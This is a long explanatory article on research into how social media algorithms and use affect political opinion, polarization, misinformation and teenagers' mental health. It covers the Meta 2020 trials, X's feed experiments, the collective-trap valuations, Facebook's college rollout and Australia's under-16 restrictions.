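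Some of the academics drew similar conclusions. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that their findings "challenge popular narratives" that blame echo chambers on social media for the problems of American democracy. The results are evidence against the idea that a user's own feed steadily radicalizes her and that a more balanced feed would soon moderate her views. They are much weaker evidence on whether the platforms changed the news and the parties, and so affected people regardless of what was in their feeds.

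Later studies of individuals mostly support the narrower claim. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic, using surveys and records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study did not depend on Meta's cooperation, which partly addresses the concern about independence. But like the 2020 experiments, it compared people who live in the same information environment.

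### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

A more technical dispute concerns the control group of the chronological-feed trial, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. According to University College Dublin, Meta began introducing 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the start of November to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible. The control group therefore used a temporarily altered feed for much of the trial.

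Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the reported gap, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

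As a rough calculation, suppose the emergency changes reduced the control group's share of untrustworthy content by 24% from 3 November onwards, which covers 51 of the trial's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the gap would have been about 32% instead of 41%. If the changes had been in effect for the whole trial, the gap without them would have been about 22%. On these assumptions, the normal algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. The 24% figure comes from comparing Facebook before and after the election, so it also reflects other changes in the news during those weeks.

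Guess and colleagues partly addressed this criticism in the original paper, writing that their results might have been different if they had compared Facebook's usual ranking system with another alternative. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat, but it concerns the choice of treatment, whereas their criticism is that the usual system itself changed during the trial and the paper did not report it. The editors of *Science*, which had published the study, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

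The dispute then widened to the whole partnership. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also argues that the findings are hard to replicate because they rely on Meta's own classifiers.

The problem affects some of the five experiments more than others. It largely did not affect the deactivation and advertising trials, which were over by 4 November. Both groups in the trials of reshares and like-minded sources had ranked feeds, and any emergency change probably reached both, so those comparisons remain fair. However, their results come from a period when Facebook was unusually restrained.

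It is harder to work out how the emergency changes affected the chronological-feed trial's results on attitudes. If Facebook's normal algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version does so less, the trial could have missed a real benefit of the chronological feed because it compared that feed with a less harmful algorithm than usual. But the emergency changes also widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the groups, and even this wider difference did not lead to a detectable difference in polarization.

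The emergency changes were also the kind of platform-wide intervention that the trials could not study. Meta made them for everyone at about the same time, and the public does not know when most of them began or what each one did. Researchers can estimate what happened to the supply of untrustworthy news, but they have no comparable group of Americans who went without the changes.

### Whether the results expire

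In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the social scientist Kevin Munger calls these experiments beautiful but doubts that anyone can use them. He argues that platforms change so quickly that knowledge about them goes out of date before it can guide a decision. The chronological-feed trial on Instagram ran in 2020, and in 2021 Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed to compete with TikTok. Munger writes that the paper was "already historical" by the time it appeared in 2023.

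Munger thinks the usual remedy, repeating the study, is impossible here because Meta's situation has changed and the platforms of 2020 no longer exist. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, agrees at least that the opportunity is rare. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, summarizes a commentary in which Tucker and his colleague Jenny Allen note that such experiments generally need the platform's collaboration and seldom get it.

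Allcott and colleagues do not know what would have happened if the deactivation trial had been run in another year or outside an election, but they think its results can inform what people expect of social media in the final weeks of a high-profile national election. Munger accepts that evidence can shift people's expectations. He objects to the paper's stronger claim that the study can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy, because nobody has specified what people could say before the study that they cannot say now.

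Deactivation trials in several elections give some evidence on how fast such results go out of date. Leaving Facebook before the 2018 US midterms reduced people's knowledge of the news by about as much as it did in 2020. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a trial during the 2022 French presidential election that also agreed with earlier work on news knowledge, so this effect has held over four years and in a second country.

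The effect on polarization has been less stable. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on political issues by a significant 0.10 standard deviations, but the 2020 trial ruled out effects larger than 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that Facebook adds little, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. Either way, a prediction for 2020 based on the 2018 result would have been wrong. Munger's warning therefore seems right for polarization but too pessimistic for news knowledge. This may be because a news source informs people in much the same way from year to year, while its effect on their opinions depends on what else they hear.

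### What ranking teaches publishers to produce

All of these trials changed how posts reached users without changing which posts existed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has neglected how algorithms affect which posts people create. When a ranking system gives some messages more attention, the people who post learn which messages spread and make more of them, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone.

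In Felton's similar example, a newspaper becomes gloomier, and the change reaches every feed, including the control group's. If Clementson is right, the chronological-feed trial therefore could not have detected the algorithm's main effect. He uses this to explain how the risks to the information environment can be serious even though results on short-term persuasion are weak.

The argument has several steps, some better supported than others. The first is that ranking rewards divisive material. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with posts from a chronological timeline. After reading the algorithm's selection, users felt better about their own political side and worse about the other. This suggests that the algorithm does reward divisive material, but the study measured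 reactions to individual posts, so it does not show a lasting change in anyone's attitudes. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* links hostile posts about the other side to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter. That evidence is correlational and does not separate the effect of the algorithms from that of users' own tastes.

Next, the people who post have to respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of US politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. But users pay attention to rude politicians without an algorithm's help, so this example does not isolate the effect of ranking.

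Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, offers the most direct test. He matched the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found the online versions more ideologically slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of the print headlines.

Print is a useful comparison because no algorithm ranks the headlines in a printed newspaper. If the news had become calmer, both print and online headlines should have changed. This is the logic of a difference-in-differences study, which compares changes over time between a more exposed group and a less exposed one. The speed of the response also suggests that editors were choosing their headlines with Facebook in mind. But the test relies on a single announcement, and anything else that affected only online headlines at the same time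 would produce the same result. It also covers professional newsrooms, which can watch their traffic and react within days. Ordinary users and small publishers may learn more slowly or not at all.

*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, uses a mathematical model to show how a feedback loop between users' behaviour and ranking can amplify misinformation and polarization. A model can show that this mechanism is coherent, but not how large its effect is on a real platform.

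The last step, in which a changed supply of news changes readers' attitudes, has the least support. None of these studies shows that readers became more hostile because editors or politicians had adapted to an algorithm. The 2020 trials provide some evidence against it. A chronological feed cut the uncivil content that Facebook users saw by almost half for three months, with no detectable effect on polarization. If slightly angrier news can divide a country, one might expect a much calmer feed to have some effect on its readers.

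The supply-side argument could still be right if three months was too short, or if the angrier news also reaches people through television, newspapers and conversation, which a change to one feed doesn't affect. Both explanations are plausible, and testing them would require a change that reached publishers as well as readers. The null result may also be specific to Facebook in 2020. When Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked hostile political posts on X for ten days during the 2024 campaign, affective polarization did change.

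## Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

In the 2020 chronological-feed trial, researchers took a ranking algorithm away from people who had used it for years. On X, formerly Twitter, some users in 2023 still chose a chronological feed, so researchers could also switch the algorithm on for them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did both in the same study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

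### An experiment without the company's help

X offered every user two tabs. In "For you", an algorithm chose and ordered the posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow. "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Since anyone could pick either tab, the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one.

The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month, asked which tab they normally used, and assigned them to either tab with equal probability. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned tab and taking a second survey about seven weeks later. They could earn up to $10 in total, including $4.50 for letting a browser extension record their feeds. Between July and September 2023, 4,965 people completed the study.

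About 3,760 of them had started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and about 1,200 on the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one for each starting feed, and each compares users who switched to the other feed with users who stayed.

The researchers could not see most people's choice of tab. About 85% said they had kept to their assignment always or most of the time, and 89% of those who ran the extension were on the correct tab. The analysis compares people by assigned tab, whether or not they complied, which keeps the groups comparable but slightly dilutes the effects.

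### Opinions moved in one direction only

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
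| All opinions on policy and current news, combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Party identification and affective polarization, combined | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

(SD stands for standard deviations.) The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are.

One significant result and one insignificant result do not by themselves show that two effects differ. But if switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the two combined effects on opinion would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the standard error implied by the published p-values. A small sample does not explain the null result either, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment.

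The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*.

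### The accounts people kept following

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each tab. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm also showed more posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and far fewer from news organizations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Seven weeks of using the algorithm also changed what they would see without it. Gauthier and colleagues found that these participants' chronological "Following" tabs contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the tabs of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

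Long-standing users of the algorithm who switched it off did not detectably change the kinds of accounts they followed. The researchers therefore propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they like, and that these accounts keep influencing them after they switch it off.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, because nobody in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The researchers combined results from people who had just received the algorithm and people who had long used it. A third group, given the algorithm for seven weeks and then moved back to their old feed, would have tested the explanation directly. One of the researchers, Philine Widmer, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the team had not expected such a one-directional result, so they probably arrived at the explanation after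 seeing the data.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two kinds of user. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, but they could not rule out unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016 and users have to opt out of it, so many chronological users had probably seen it before, and for them the experiment measured the effect of returning to it.

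### Joining trials and quitting trials

Hysteresis means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate it with the language app Duolingo. If researchers asked long-time users to stop for a week, the users would remain about as fluent as before, but this would not mean that the app had taught them nothing.

Felton draws the same distinction for social media by imagining a joining trial, which recruits teenagers who have never used it, and a quitting trial, which recruits daily users. No one could take part in both. The difference is clearest when each group's treatment history, meaning its whole record of exposure, is written out. Felton's examples involve 16-year-olds:

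| Comparison | Exposed group | Unexposed group |
|---|---|---|
| X, switching on | Chronological feed, then 7 weeks of the algorithm | Chronological feed throughout |
| X, switching off | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then 7 weeks of the chronological feed |
| Joining trial | 16 years without social media, then 3 weeks with it | 16 years and 3 weeks without it |
| Quitting trial | 14 years without, then 2 years and 3 weeks with it | 14 years without, 2 years with it, then 3 weeks without |
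| The claim that social media harmed teenagers | 14 years without, then 2 years with it | 16 years without |

Both groups in the quitting trial have used social media for two years. If those years had effects that three weeks of quitting cannot undo, the effects are equal in both groups and the comparison misses them. An ordinary trial misses the effects of an environment both groups share for the same reason, but here the missing effects come from each participant's own past.

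A small model shows how large the discrepancy can be:

outcome = a + p × (uses it now) + q × (has used it)

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. The effect of present use is *p*, and the effect that remains after use stops is *q*. In a joining trial, the treated group averages *a* + *p* + *q* and the control group averages *a*, so the trial measures *p* + *q*. In a quitting trial, those who continue average *a* + *p* + *q* and those who quit average *a* + *q*, so quitting changes the outcome by −*p*. If *q* makes up nearly all of the total effect, the quitting trial finds almost nothing.

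For the combined opinions on X, p + q is 0.12 and −p is 0.02, so p is about −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and q is about 0.14. On these numbers, the whole effect is trace if the two kinds of user would respond alike.

The two trials give effects of the same size when q is zero, meaning that only present use matters. They also roughly agree when the trace fades within the trial. If half of it faded every two weeks, seven weeks off the algorithm would remove about 91% of it, and switching off would have almost the opposite effect of switching on. If half of it faded every year, seven weeks would remove only about 9%, a change of about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for the X experiment to detect. A null result from a short quitting trial is therefore compatible with a permanent effect, a slowly fading effect, or no effect.

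Past use can also change how people react to stopping, an effect the model leaves out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that long-term smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and may gain weight. A trial that ended then would make smoking appear to improve mood and limit weight gain.

### What this changes about the 2020 results

The switching-off experiment on X closely resembles the 2020 chronological-feed trial, and neither found an effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Facebook and Instagram users, like X users, may have kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. People who deactivate their own account also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, which might explain why deactivation trials have sometimes changed political views when changing the feed order did not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter)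 algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the X results complementary to Meta's rather than contradictory.

This is a plausible reading, but no one has run the switching-on experiment on Facebook. Facebook feeds may also depend more than X feeds on friends whom users know offline, and less on accounts that an algorithm introduced. Switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarization either, so the X results give little reason to reinterpret the 2020 null on that outcome. The X results mainly weaken the inference that, if removing the algorithm did not change people's opinions on issues, the algorithm never changed them.

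Both experiments on X still measure individual effects. The philosopher Belén Laspra notes in the Science Media Centre Spain article that journalists and politicians carry material from X into the news, where it reaches people who never open the app. A joining trial detects effects that a quitting trial misses because of participants' own past use, but it does not measure the effect of everyone else's use.

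### Reranking hostile posts

Affective polarization did change in another experiment on X, which altered the feed more selectively. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

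Participants saw an unchanged feed for three days, and then the treatments ran for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

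The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three to three and a half years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the effects could be much smaller, but the two experiments are more convincing together than either alone because both found effects in the expected direction. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience on X, so few probably guessed what result the researchers wanted.

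The first experiment reduced existing users' exposure to hostile posts and still changed their feelings about the other party, so *p* in the model is not zero for this outcome. Hysteresis is therefore not a general rule about social media, and researchers have to check for it in each outcome separately. The results weakly suggest some hysteresis even here, since a 23% increase in exposure changed feelings about as much as a 91% cut, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. No one measured whether feelings returned to their old level once the feed went back to normal.

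### Why this trial found an effect and the 2020 trials did not

The results conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 trial of like-minded sources could have missed an effect equal to about three years' growth in affective polarization, and an effect of that size would lie at the edge of the Facebook deactivation trial's confidence interval. This comparison is rough because the teams measured polarization and its growth in different ways.

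The treatments also differed in how much uncivil or hostile content they removed. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. On X, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment, and the extension removed nearly all of them. Piccardi and colleagues argue that earlier trials changed the order or source of posts and affected polarizing content only incidentally.

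This explanation has the most direct support, because researchers varied hostile content on its own and feelings moved in both directions. It also fits the feed-switching experiment, which made a much blunter change to the feed on the same platform and found no change in affective polarization. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* had found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured posts hostile to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations, but that may be too small a change in exposure to show up in people's attitudes.

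The 2020 chronological feed result is harder to explain, since that feed cut uncivil content by almost half without a detectable effect. But if uncivil posts were about 3% of those feeds, the cut was only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with nearly ten for hostile posts on X. Uncivil posts also differ from posts that attack the other party or democratic rules.

Several other explanations remain untested. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened. Politics or social issues made up 32% of the posts that participants viewed, whereas about 7% of content on Facebook in 2020 was political. The platform, the election and the length of treatment also differed. A week of calmer posts might have an effect that wears off over three months as people get used to the new feed. In the X trial, anger and sadness changed when participants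 answered questions inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so at least some of the effects were brief. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply the same reranking to Facebook and X in the same months and keep surveying people after the reranking ended.

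## Teenagers, social media and quitting alone

Quitting trials also play a large part in the dispute over teenagers' mental health. Since about 2012, more American teenagers have reported depression and distress, and rates of self-harm have risen. Suicide rates have also risen, starting around 2008. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt attribute much of this decline in mental health to smartphones and social media. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers disagree. In many trials, people who stopped using social media for a few weeks felt only slightly better. The critics argue that quitting should help far more if social media were the main cause, so other causes must explain most of the decline.

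Felton wrote his paper in reply to this inference. He takes no position on whether the measured effects are small, but argues that even if they are, we can learn little from them about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined social media.

### How much quitting helps

The largest quitting trial is the 2020 deactivation study. Allcott and colleagues asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The table compares the improvement after deactivation with other differences in emotional state.

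| Comparison | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, all participants | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook, all participants | 0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18–24 | 0.111 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 |
| Worsening of distress among Americans aged 18–24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats in the trial | 0.48 |

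On the original survey scale, the average improvement is equivalent to about 4% of people changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Small shifts in the average can matter more at the extreme. If distress follows a bell curve and 10% of young women are above some threshold for severe distress, raising distress by 0.111 standard deviations for all of them would increase that share to about 12%, and raising it by 0.37 would increase it to about 18%.

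The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Reason (2025) that the study "found no reliable evidence" that cutting social media time improves mental health. That fairly describes the Instagram result, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The Facebook result remained clearly significant after the same correction. Ferguson also objected that the six weeks before a presidential election reveal little about everyday use.

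The result for young women fits Haidt's account, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. For Facebook, the benefits were larger for people over 35. Everyone in the trial was at least 18, so it contains no direct evidence on younger teenagers.

Participants who left Instagram also moved all the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. The trial therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube and other apps, whereas the claim about teenagers compares a childhood with social media to one without it.

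Allcott and colleagues calculate that leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of 18-to-24-year-olds by an amount equal to about 17% of the rise in young people's distress since 2008. They warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of that rise, because a whole country adopting it over 15 years could have a very different effect from one person leaving for five extra weeks.

### A few weeks alone and many years together

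Felton replies that the trials differ from the claim about teenagers in three ways. The trials study quitting, while the claim is about joining, and the effects of quitting and joining can differ when past use has lasting effects, as may have happened on X. The trials and the claim also differ in how long the change lasts and how many people make it.

Most of the trials Felton discusses lasted one to three weeks. He imagines a heavy user, Alice, who has a habit of comparing herself with classmates and influencers. Three weeks off social media may do little to break that habit, but three years might break it. Felton also acknowledges that a short trial could exaggerate the benefit if quitting improves her mood only at first.

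Alice also quits alone, so other people's use can still affect her in the ways Felton describes. Her friends may show her posts, their moods may spread to her, she may be excluded from a social life that has moved online, and she may get her news from outlets that have adapted to social media. Because quitting can itself exclude her, she may feel no better, or even worse, after she quits, even if the platform was harming her. She might feel much better if her friends quit with her.

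The channels also differ in how many people would have to quit to remove their effects. A group of close friends could remove much of their effect on one another by quitting together, and a whole school could remove more. A large part of a country would have to quit to reverse the changes in the news. A study in which whole schools quit could therefore come close to measuring the population-level effect if friends matter most, but it would miss much of that effect if institutions such as the news matter most.

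Felton does not claim that social media caused most of the decline. He thinks economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too, and he sees no established method for dividing a national trend among its causes. His argument removes one objection to Haidt and Twenge without providing evidence that they are right, since small effects from quitting alone are compatible with either a large or a small population-level effect.

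To tell which of these possibilities is right, researchers need evidence on what happens when people quit or join together. Felton cites one unpublished trial that randomized whole groups. He treats it as suggestive evidence that quitting together helps each person more, though only about a third of the other group members complied. Two larger studies address the question without randomizing groups.

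### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then together. The final sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers offered each student a series of sums and narrowed down the smallest one she would accept. A computer would then generate the actual offer. If it was above her minimum, she would receive the full offer, so she had no reason to overstate her price. They asked about three situations:

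1. She leaves and everyone else stays.
2. She decides whether to leave after the researchers have asked all other participating students at her university to do so for money.
3. She decides for all the participating students, including herself, whether everyone leaves or everyone stays.

In the third situation, students could give up money to make everyone leave, or demand money to accept it.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
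|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required to leave when others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first row gives the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and it suggests that both platforms make students better off. The last row suggests the opposite. Both results make sense if staying on TikTok is bad for a student but being the only one off it is worse.

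The TikTok sums imply a value for each situation a student could be in. The table sets the value of a campus without TikTok at zero and treats the second question as if all the other students had left:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She has left | −$79 | $0 |

The average student is better off using TikTok by $55 if other students stay on it and by $39 if they leave. But if everyone uses it, she is $24 worse off than if no one did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the a + b + c model with interaction term d, b is 39, c is −79 and d is 16. The individual effect is positive at every level of adoption, but the population-level effect, b + c + d, is −24. An experiment that measured only what one student loses by leaving would give the wrong sign for the population-level effect.

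When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They also repeated the experiment with map apps, which should not make non-users feel excluded. Students wanted to keep those apps, both for themselves and for everyone, so the method does not automatically produce a negative result.

The evidence that users are trapped is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users were willing to pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for four weeks, compared with 46% of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept this. A simpler question reversed the ranking, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying they would prefer a world without the platform. The questions differ in scope, but the conflicting answers make it hard to say how many users are trapped on either platform.

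Nobody has observed what happens when a whole campus leaves a platform. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only at a university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, and they never reached that share. They concede that this "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that the deactivation would happen at 45% on average, so many of them took the choice seriously, but they were still predicting how they would feel. About half of the active users declined to take part, and they probably valued the platforms more than those who took part.

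The sums measure what students want, which may differ from what is good for their mental health. A student might demand $55 because TikTok helps her, because she would miss her friends, or because she finds it hard to stop. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy summary, argues that the results support restricting features that make it unpleasant to stay off a platform. That conclusion follows more directly from the evidence than any claim about depression.

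### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early rollout was close to an experiment on whole communities. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached each college with a large national survey of students' health from 2000 to 2008.

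Comparing colleges with and without Facebook would mix its effect with older differences between them. Comparing one college before and after would mix it with everything else that changed in those years. A difference-in-differences study combines both comparisons. Suppose Facebook reaches College A between two surveys, while College B does not have it yet:

| Students with severe depression | First survey | Second survey | Change |
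|---|---|---|---|
| College A (gets Facebook) | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| College B (no Facebook yet) | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The change at College B estimates what would have happened at College A without Facebook. Subtracting it from the change at College A leaves an effect of 3 percentage points. The colleges can start with different rates of depression, but the calculation assumes that both rates would have risen by the same number of points if Facebook had not arrived. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the two rates changed by similar amounts before Facebook arrived, but they cannot observe how College A's rate would have changed afterwards without it.

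In a staggered rollout, a product reaches different groups at different times, so researchers can repeat this comparison for each arrival. A standard analysis can be misleading, however, because it also uses colleges that already have Facebook as controls for colleges that are just getting it. If Facebook's effect grows over time, students who got it earlier are still getting worse, and subtracting their change makes the effect look too small. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also used newer methods that leave out these comparisons. Those methods could follow the effect for only a few semesters, because no controls remain once the last group has the product.

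Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers estimate that this equals a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was largest among the students most at risk of mental illness and appeared to grow with longer exposure.

About 85% of students at colleges with Facebook had joined by September 2005, but the survey did not ask who had an account. The estimate therefore covers everyone on campus, including students who stayed off Facebook, and includes much of the effect of friends' use. It excludes any change that reached all colleges at once, such as gloomier news.

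Facebook's arrival on campus increased severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations. In the deactivation trial before the 2018 midterms, quitting Facebook individually reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues point out that these similar figures are consistent with most of the harm coming from a person's own use. If so, c within a campus is small, which counts against the idea that friends' use greatly multiplies the harm. But the researchers urge caution because the two studies differ in period, population and method. The trial also measured the effect of quitting, so lasting effects of earlier use could have reduced its estimate.

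The researchers also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They divide their estimated effect, 2.96 percentage points, by the total increase of about 12.15 points. This assumes that students kept using Facebook at similar rates, that its effect stayed the same for 15 years, and that the effect did not accumulate. Their finding that harm grew with exposure casts doubt on the last assumption. Facebook also had no news feed in 2004, so the 24% is better treated as a sign that the effect could be substantial, not as a measurement.

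### Whether the colleges were comparable

In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, who also worked on the 2012 voting study, questions the parallel-trends assumption. Facebook went first to elite universities and reached many community colleges last. The clearest comparison is between these two groups, because for two semesters only the first had Facebook, but they are also the groups that differ most. Students in the first group had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as the effect that the study attributes to it.

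The invented colleges show why a gap at the start matters. Depression at College B rose from 10% to 12%, an increase of two percentage points, or a fifth. If depression at College A would also have risen by two points without Facebook, to 22%, the effect of Facebook was three points. If it would have risen by a fifth, to 24%, the effect was one point. The data fit both assumptions, and the choice between them matters less when the groups start at the same level.

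The result is also statistically significant only when both the first and last groups are included. Without the first, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, though Eckles grants that this drop may be chance. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if those students were more vulnerable to begin with, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's.

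The original paper includes analyses that partly address this criticism. Mental health in the different groups did not clearly diverge before Facebook arrived, although Eckles notes that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful divergence. Allowing each group its own steady trend lowered the result only slightly, to 0.077. Another analysis compared students at the same college in the same semester who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, so it did not depend on elite universities and community colleges following parallel trends.

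Eckles still considers the approach more promising than most research on social media because it includes the effects of friends' use. The study is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm on campuses, but weak evidence of how much, and even weaker evidence about 13-year-olds using TikTok.

### Australia's under-16 restrictions

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to restrict social media for a whole age group. The law requires TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and other large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that systematically fail to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government has announced plans to double the maximum.

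The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is tracking the outcomes in a two-year study that surveyed more than 4,000 people for its first report, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the results for the first three months:

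| Under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Most under-16s who had accounts before the restrictions had kept them or opened new ones. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms. There was also no clear sign that children moved to chatbots instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

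A smaller study led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the restrictions until three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some had fake accounts, and others borrowed accounts from friends or family. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

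None of these figures measures mental health, and low compliance would make any effect on it very hard to detect. Suppose, generously, that going from universal use to no use would improve teenagers' mental health by 0.37 standard deviations, as much as young American adults' distress worsened after 2008. If the benefit were proportional to the fall in use, a fall of 4.4 percentage points would improve the average by about 0.016 standard deviations. With 4,000 different children in each survey, chance would typically move the measured change by about 0.022 standard deviations. A null result at this stage would therefore be compatible with social media having caused a decline of 0.37 standard deviations.

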